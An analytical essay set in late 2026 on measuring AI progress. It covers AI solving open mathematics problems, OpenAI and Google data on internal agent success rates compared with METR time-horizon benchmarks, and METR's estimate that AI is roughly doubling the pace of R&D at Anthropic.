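The trend in FrontierMath scores would have been more useful to her. A straight line from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 reaches about 63% by September 2026. Benchmark scores more often follow an S-shaped curve, and a logistic curve through the same two points gives about 84%. From either forecast, she could have predicted that AI would soon solve most of the problems on the easier tiers. Both forecasts would still have been too low, since Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier.

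But she could not tell from scores on problems with known answers how much harder the unsolved ones would be, and experts looking at much the same evidence disagreed. In January, Litt saw AI as a contest-level solver, while Epoch AI already expected it to solve open problems soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, predicted before the results of 2026 that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years" and that a few might be high-profile, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. He was right about the kind of result, though it came sooner than his words suggested. Forecasts for individual problems were less accurate. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that one week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035.

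So the number theorist could have learned from the trend that routine thesis problems were at risk and advised her student accordingly, even though she could not have predicted which problem would be solved in which year.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objects to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that understanding had improved, but it stops being one if AI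 produces solutions faster than people can absorb them.

For a similar reason, Narayanan and Kapoor object to defining AGI by test scores. But the medallists are writing about what happens to human understanding, and their argument doesn't imply that AI reasons badly or that its proofs contain no ideas.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is closer to the medallists. He expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use them for many new things, some practical, and sees that as a reason to keep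 human understanding central.

The aftermath of the Riemann proof gives some support to each side. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that within five days, Claude and researchers at Anthropic had cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Explanation can evidently speed up too. But AI did much of the work on the longer accounts, which run to more than 1,000 pages each, and a person who can follow the 15 steps is still far from able to use the method on another problem.

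### Beyond problems with checkable answers

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to anything that one can definitely test, including parts of the work of improving AI. It is harder to tell whether practice at mathematics and programming also improves reasoning where no test exists. Researchers could isolate the effect of mathematics by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practised mathematics, and then having experts judge both on open-ended work. Comparing finished products can't isolate this effect, because companies train each model on many things at once.

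The indirect evidence is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 is the best sign of transfer, since its games look nothing like theorems and Astra had to learn each one from scratch. But a computer still checks whether Astra has won. METR found the models much weaker on work that needs human judges, even as their time horizons on automatically checkable tasks kept growing.

A model can also do badly on tasks with checkable answers. Even with tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and it scored lower on AutomationBench, the test of multi-step office work. Its mathematical ability had not carried over evenly to other tasks that a computer can mark.

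Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* cites an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the units of text that models process, without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence of a limit on AI, because physicists have been failing at the same problem for decades. The article argues more convincingly that several theories can be free of contradictions, and only an experiment can show which of them describes the world. A physicist therefore can't check an answer as fast as Lean's users checked the Riemann proof.

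Choosing the question may be harder still. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to suspect that this was possible when it seemed impossible, and then develop the mathematics. The mathematician doubts that today's AI could have done this by itself. Giving a current model the problem wouldn't settle the matter, because the solution is in its training data. A version of Hassabis's Einstein Test with a training cut-off of about 2000 would be fairer.

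## Programming and research work inside OpenAI and Google

METR and ARC Prize test AI on tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. But engineers at AI companies ask agents for whatever the day's work requires. Their requests are sometimes a single vague sentence, and they may not know whether the task is possible. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their agents succeed at such requests, which forecasters can use to check the benchmark trends.

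### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI released its first figures on 6 September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). They come from everyday use of coding agents in its research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks people gave them. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed, whereas METR times people doing its tasks where it can.

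The figures describe real requests, but OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which probably favours work with clear, quick results. Tests can show within minutes whether an agent has fixed a bug, but it may take months to learn whether an experiment it suggested was a good idea.

The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks, but a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which also works under human direction.

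On 18 November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which uses an updated method and gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle appears to have more than doubled in seven months.

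The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two rates to the three in OpenAI's introduction:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
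| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Part of the spread may come from differences in how much damage a mistake does. An agent that misreads a chart while monitoring a training run can look again, but one that launches a run with a wrong setting can waste a lot of computing power. METR has acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes like this and that few require careful use of a limited resource. None of them involves coordinating with other agents. Work at an AI company ordinarily involves all three.

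TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes assignments that appeared finished but had mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct. If the classifier missed some of those mistakes, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

### What the staff handed over

OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If staff moved a quarter of their requests from inference code, where agents succeed 25% of the time, to monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, the overall success rate would rise by 13.5 percentage points without any agent having improved. They would have to move about 43% of their requests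 to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%.

OpenAI found that between January and August, its staff's use of agents grew notably for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But it also found people delegating higher-level tasks, which would lower the overall success rate.

Heavier use could also lower the success rate. The median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. By then more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once at busy times. Someone with 16 agents can give a few of them tasks that are unlikely to succeed, and each failure lowers the success rate even though the researcher loses almost nothing. So it is unclear whether the true improvement was larger or smaller than the published one.

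People did most of the thinking about what to do, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models. Success rates don't reflect this division of work, because no one had delegated the choice of ideas to the agents.

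### Google's figures

Google DeepMind published its own data in October in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's main finding on AI research was no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some components. That same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement because Gemini models were helping to build the next Gemini.

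The two statements are compatible, since a model can help with a project without making it much faster. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but in September people had fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an agent and had to amend or direct the rest. These figures give very different impressions of how much programming has been automated, and the 11.9% figure would be more useful to an employer deciding how many programmers to hire.

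The share of fully delegated changes was 7.5% in April, so it rose by 4.4 percentage points in five months. It will reach 50% in spring 2030 if it keeps rising by that amount every five months, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same factor. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which projection is right, and growth by a constant factor must eventually stop because a share can't exceed 100%.

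Google also combines 92 tests into an internal index of how good its models are. Since April the index has risen about 30% faster than before, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

### Naam's comparison

Google's report, like OpenAI's, has a chart of success by length of task, though only for one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both companies' charts to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

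He then estimated what METR's method would give for the same companies' models. METR's own tasks are too easy for the newest models, so he worked from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five points on the index. The resulting estimates are 33 times as long as the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. In hours:

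| Company | Real work | Estimate from benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | About 8.8 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | About 6.2 hours | 41 |

An agent that can be trusted with a day's work is very different from one that can be trusted for a quarter of an hour. The original *AI 2027* scenario is even less accurate. It had agents doing tasks of several months by now, measured on a scale like METR's, and Naam estimates that this is more than 100 times too high.

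If the gap between the benchmark and real work stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, because 33 times is about five doublings, at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer each year. Naam bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

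### How much of the gap is real

Naam knows that the two sides of his comparison measure human working time differently. METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. He answers that gaps of 33 and 41 times are far larger than that, but the difference in speed can still explain part of them. If OpenAI's estimates reflect an insider's speed and the full factor of ten applies, the 8.8 hours shrink to 53 minutes and the ratio falls from 33 to 3.3. With a factor of three, which is more plausible as an average, the ratio falls to 11. A good share of the discrepancy may therefore come from how fast the people are assumed to work rather than from what the AI can do.

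Impossible requests also shorten the horizons, and they affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose agents follow METR's curve with b = 1, so that their 80% horizon is a quarter of their 50% horizon. Suppose also that 15% of requests are impossible because the person left out something essential, asked for something that can't be done or gave the agent a broken tool. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agents must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. That reduces their 80% horizon by 75%, while their 50% horizon falls by only 30%.

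Naam corrected for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, so his 16 minutes is higher than the figure in OpenAI's chart. He reports that his conclusions change little across the range of uncertainty. He describes no such correction to Google's nine minutes, so the difference between the two companies may be smaller than it looks.

Someone measuring the agent's ability should leave out hopeless requests, but someone deciding whether to replace a programmer with the agent should probably count them against it, because a good programmer would have asked what the request meant.

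The choice of 80% also affects the claim that the gap is growing. OpenAI's published rates are enough for a rough check with METR's formula, taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the shorter group and 5.7 hours as the middle of the longer one:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

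The 80% row is less reliable than the 50% row because it extends a curve through two points to tasks much shorter than those at either point. Its agreement with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, but it still supports his observation that the 80% horizon has hardly changed. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range METR has found on its benchmark.

The 50% horizon on real work shows little sign of falling further behind the benchmark. METR's record in March was about 12 hours, or 14 times the real-work figure. By autumn, recent models were reportedly managing a working week on METR's newer tasks, about 18 times the real-work figure by then. METR's March estimate was too uncertain for the change from 14 to 18 to be meaningful.

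Agents inside OpenAI thus seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. One explanation is that a fixed share of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vagueness or missing context, and that newer models do little to overcome these problems. Another is that the classifier makes mistakes. If it marks one in ten good results as failures, measured success can hardly rise above 90%, however capable the agents are. Naam's chart is a good reason to be cautious about leaving agents unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence that AI progress has slowed.

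METR conceded much of Naam's case before he made it. In January, METR (2026) published a note on the limits of time horizons, with examples of how much they differ between fields. AI's horizon was similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

But these concessions don't fully address Naam's point. METR compared software with other kinds of work, while he found a gap between software work on a benchmark and software work in an office. Many readers of METR's chart would have expected those two to be close.

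### Trials with and without AI

An agent's success rate doesn't measure whether the person using it got more done. An agent that succeeds half the time may save hours, or checking its work may take more time than it saves. The best way to find out is a trial that randomly selects who may use AI.

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own work, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. When using AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%.

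Yet on METR's own benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Both results can be true, because the developers had worked on their projects for years and knew things about the code that no model did. They also spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and cleaning up what it wrote. A newcomer to the same project might have gained from the same tools.

METR doubts that this result still holds. In February 2026 it reported a second trial with newer tools, in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR also had trouble getting developers to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the trial probably understated the speed-up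 and decided to change its design. OpenAI's data have a related flaw, because people also choose which tasks enter that sample.

The first trial is a reason to be careful with the many figures that rest on opinion, because the developers misjudged the effect of AI on work they had just done themselves by almost 40 percentage points. Google based its finding of no significant acceleration on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, who were judging a whole company.

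OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each does about 1.7 times as much work. *My picture of the present in AI*, a commentator's essay from spring 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The two estimates are close, but both are judgements, and nobody has run a trial to confirm them.

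A speed-up of 1.6 or 1.7 would still be a large change from early 2025, but far smaller than the growth in METR's time horizons, which rose more than tenfold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. Productivity and task length are different quantities and need not rise at the same rate.

### Fixed tasks and changing work

Before Google released Gemini 4, employees with direct access told Bloomberg that it did well on benchmarks but less well in actual use, especially on some coding tasks. Google denied this, and another employee said that rigorous tests had found no such weakness, according to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. Both sides accepted that the benchmark scores were good, so the scores couldn't settle the disagreement, but records of which requests the model had completed might have.

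These records also show weaknesses that benchmarks don't test for, such as System X's inability to remember corrections. Each time someone had to repeat a correction, it would count as an intervention. If nobody noticed the mistake in time, the task would count as a failure.

It is hard to tell from the records why a number has changed. OpenAI's success rate can rise because the model is better, because staff have learned to write clearer requests, or because they have stopped asking for things that never work. METR gives every model the same tasks, so a higher score must come from the model or the software around it. Outsiders can also test a new model on a benchmark within days, whereas only OpenAI can examine OpenAI's requests. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures in comparable detail.

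OpenAI could combine the two methods by saving a few hundred staff requests from March, with the code and data as they were when each request was made, and giving them to each new model. The requests would still be vague and lack context, but changes in the staff's habits would no longer affect the results. An AI company could publish the success rates without revealing the requests.

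## Whether AI progress is speeding up at Anthropic

To tell whether AI progress is accelerating, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years, but most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier.

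### How the index works

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that not every model has to take every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks overlap.

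Suppose an old model scores 20% on an easy test. A middle model scores 80% on the same test and 20% on a harder one, and a new model scores 80% on the harder one. The old and new models never took the same test, but they can be compared through the middle model, which took both. If both tests have a steepness of 1, each model is about 2.8 units of ability above the previous one, so the new model is about 5.5 units above the old one. If the harder test has a steepness of only 0.5, the gap between the middle and new models is twice as large. Three models are too few to determine the steepness, so the method needs a lot of data.

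Epoch AI publishes curves that convert points on the index back into benchmark scores, since a point has no meaning of its own. GPT-5 nano, at about 139 points, scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini, at 142, scored 19%. The same three-point difference would hardly have changed the score on an easy benchmark where both models were already near the maximum. Points can also be roughly converted into time horizons. In Naam's comparison, METR's 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points.

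The scores determine the order of the models much better than the distances between them. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores, but a straight trend would then bend upwards. Saying that progress has doubled in speed therefore assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. The link to time horizons gives some reason to accept this, because task length has roughly doubled with each fixed increase in points.

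Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's scale began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The index also can't measure how close AI is to human ability. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that no single scale can produce both patterns, and uses four. A forecaster therefore couldn't label any score on the ordinary, single-scale ECI "AGI".

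### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after working on it from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw data on training, computing power and research progress, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They also saw scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

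Anthropic's version of the ECI combines public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Using this index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

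METR judges, from the index and other evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader work.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, and steady growth can't explain a change of speed.

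If compute kept growing as before, better methods must account for all of the acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of how much faster those methods would have to improve. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and better algorithms make it three times as productive, for a ninefold gain overall. Making two years of progress in one year would mean an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. By the same reasoning, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast as normal.

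METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the company is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The timing fits, because Claude became able to program for hours at a stretch around then. One researcher told METR that people had found promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in an 80,000 Hours podcast. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taking some part in over 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). People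 still supervised that work, and employees told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than AI working alone.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them, and because the polls didn't require careful thought. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

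Even if the figure of 12 were right, Anthropic would not develop models 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on work that employees can do 12 times as fast with AI, and the other half on waiting for experiments and training runs. The whole project would then be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized an earlier Anthropic estimate for the same confusion between individual productivity and overall progress.

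### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

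Outsiders can partly check the acceleration using public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. Readers have to trust METR on the 80%, and on its finding that no shortage of computing power, data or ideas is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, because outsiders can't check either. METR itself isn't confident in its finding about shortages, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

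There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It takes no payment for such work beyond free use of the companies' models. It also criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. And METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

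### A jump, a catch-up or a bigger budget

The philosopher Toby Ord sees a single jump in the scores. The Mythos models came from a much larger training run than their predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that the index used to rise by 12 points a year and rose by about 23 in the latest year. If the speed of progress has nearly doubled, the index will rise by about 23 points again next year. On Ord's reading, about 17 of the 23 points came from progress at the new, faster rate and 6 from a one-time jump, so the index will rise by about 17 next year. A forecaster who knows only the 23-point total can't tell which rise to expect.

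Models released after Mythos should help settle the question, and the three unreleased models are evidence against a pure jump. Mowshowitz notes that a jump was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but no longer fits once the internal models are included. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic had left unredacted. That is true, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's reading of the redacted part.

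Anthropic may instead have been catching up. A company that is behind its rivals can progress quickly by adopting methods that already work, but it has to slow down once it catches up. METR acknowledges that the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies rather than with its own past, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than Anthropic's past rate, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

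OpenAI's own version of the index has risen more slowly than Anthropic's, and Google's internal index has not sped up significantly, as would be expected if part of Anthropic's speed came from catching up. But each company chooses its own private benchmarks, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 was also ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and Anthropic's unreleased models continued the faster trend after that, when Anthropic had little left to learn from its rivals.

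The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer rising spending as another explanation. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. It has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs until 2045, so most of it can't have contributed to any speedup yet.

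METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because money also buys more staff, better data and more computing power for experiments. The two accounts also overlap. If Anthropic pays to run thousands of Claude agents on research, METR can credit the results to AI and an economist can credit them to the budget. Their forecasts would still differ, because progress that depends on fast-growing budgets will slow when revenue growth slows, unless better models increase the progress each dollar buys.

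In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd raised several of these doubts. He thought the Mythos result might be a single lucky data point, or might have come from an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. He also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

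OpenAI published evidence of a different kind in November. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of successive models on the company's own code. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms:

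| Stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then fell steeply. METR calculated in a separate note that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was so slow.

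This record differs from the ECI on when progress was fast. The ECI began to rise more quickly in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat, because training a model to reason makes it far more capable without improving its raw predictions. Someone following only the loss would have missed most of the progress of those years. An advantage of using the loss is that companies don't have to invent harder tests as models improve. But the loss can't keep falling at the same rate forever, because an unknown share of the text is inherently unpredictable.

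The data may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could make the earliest figures hard to compare with the rest, and the amount of code set aside for the test is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR's account of Anthropic is nearly the opposite. Both could be right, since they concern different companies and different measures, but OpenAI's case shows that progress can speed up sharply without AI being the main cause. The curve of Anthropic's scores is therefore weak evidence for the 80%, and support for that figure has to come from the interviews and the redacted material.

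Pachocki expects the role of AI to grow. After watching a model suddenly start solving open problems in mathematics, he thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The analogy is imperfect because a proof can be checked without an experiment, while a new training method has to be tried on expensive hardware. He responds that researchers in this field have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

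In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. This fits METR's view that training compute did not cause the acceleration, and the overestimates are a reason for caution about explanations that rely on outside guesses of training compute. None of this refutes Ord, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions.

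Kaplan's account also makes the acceleration easier to believe. If algorithms normally supply 80% of progress instead of half, they have to improve only 2.1 times as fast, rather than 2.8 times, for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

### Two years of progress in one

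Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to reach it is for Claude to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires two things:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
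- It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Once past the threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical activity in its AI development and to attempt ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in the private version, according to Rodriguez. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to two. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR concluded that the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not write the assessment, thought Anthropic had already passed a factor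 of two.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the rule is met if Anthropic *expects* a doubling and AI is a *plausible* cause. But the comparison with the fastest earlier period sets a higher bar than METR's baseline if Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025.

Anthropic soon changed its position. In its 2 November filing to American regulators, before its public share sale, it warned that it might be approaching the threshold. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The company based this on the current pace and its expectations for its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications. Unlike in the September arguments over AGI, everyone involved knew which number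 would settle the question, although only Anthropic and METR could calculate it.

### How a change of speed moves a date

Suppose some level of ability is four years away at the pace Anthropic kept up until October 2025. The estimates in this dispute lead to very different dates:

| Pace from now on | Time to reach the level |
|---|---|
| Same as before October 2025 | 4 years |
| 1.3 times as fast (METR's low figure) | 3 years 1 month |
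| 1.4 times (Ord) | 2 years 10 months |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's index) | 2 years 1 month |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 1 year 4 months |
| 1.9 times, with the pace doubling every year | 1 year 4 months |

A stricter definition of AGI that put the threshold five years away at the old pace would add only about six months at 1.9 times that pace. Forecasters learn nothing about how fast AI is progressing from whether a model is called AGI.

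Extending the average past pace doesn't solve the problem either. From March 2024 to October 2026, Anthropic spent 19 months at the old pace and 12 at the new one, for an average of about 1.35 times the old pace. A forecaster who extended that average would predict that the level is three years away. That would be a year too early if the company returns to its old pace and almost a year too late if it keeps the new one.

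Several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's report. Until then, outsiders had lacked the most informative part of the trend. It came from models that were still internal to Anthropic, and those models made it hard to believe that the speedup was a one-off jump.

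## Forecasts that replace AGI with narrower milestones

Among the forecasters who moved their dates after METR's report on Anthropic was the AI Futures Project, some of whose members co-wrote *AI 2027*. The group has largely given up the term "AGI". In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it keeps the word only as a loose name for a whole bundle of abilities, and forecasts more precise milestones instead:

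- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** in almost every kind of thinking work, AI matches or beats the leading human specialists.
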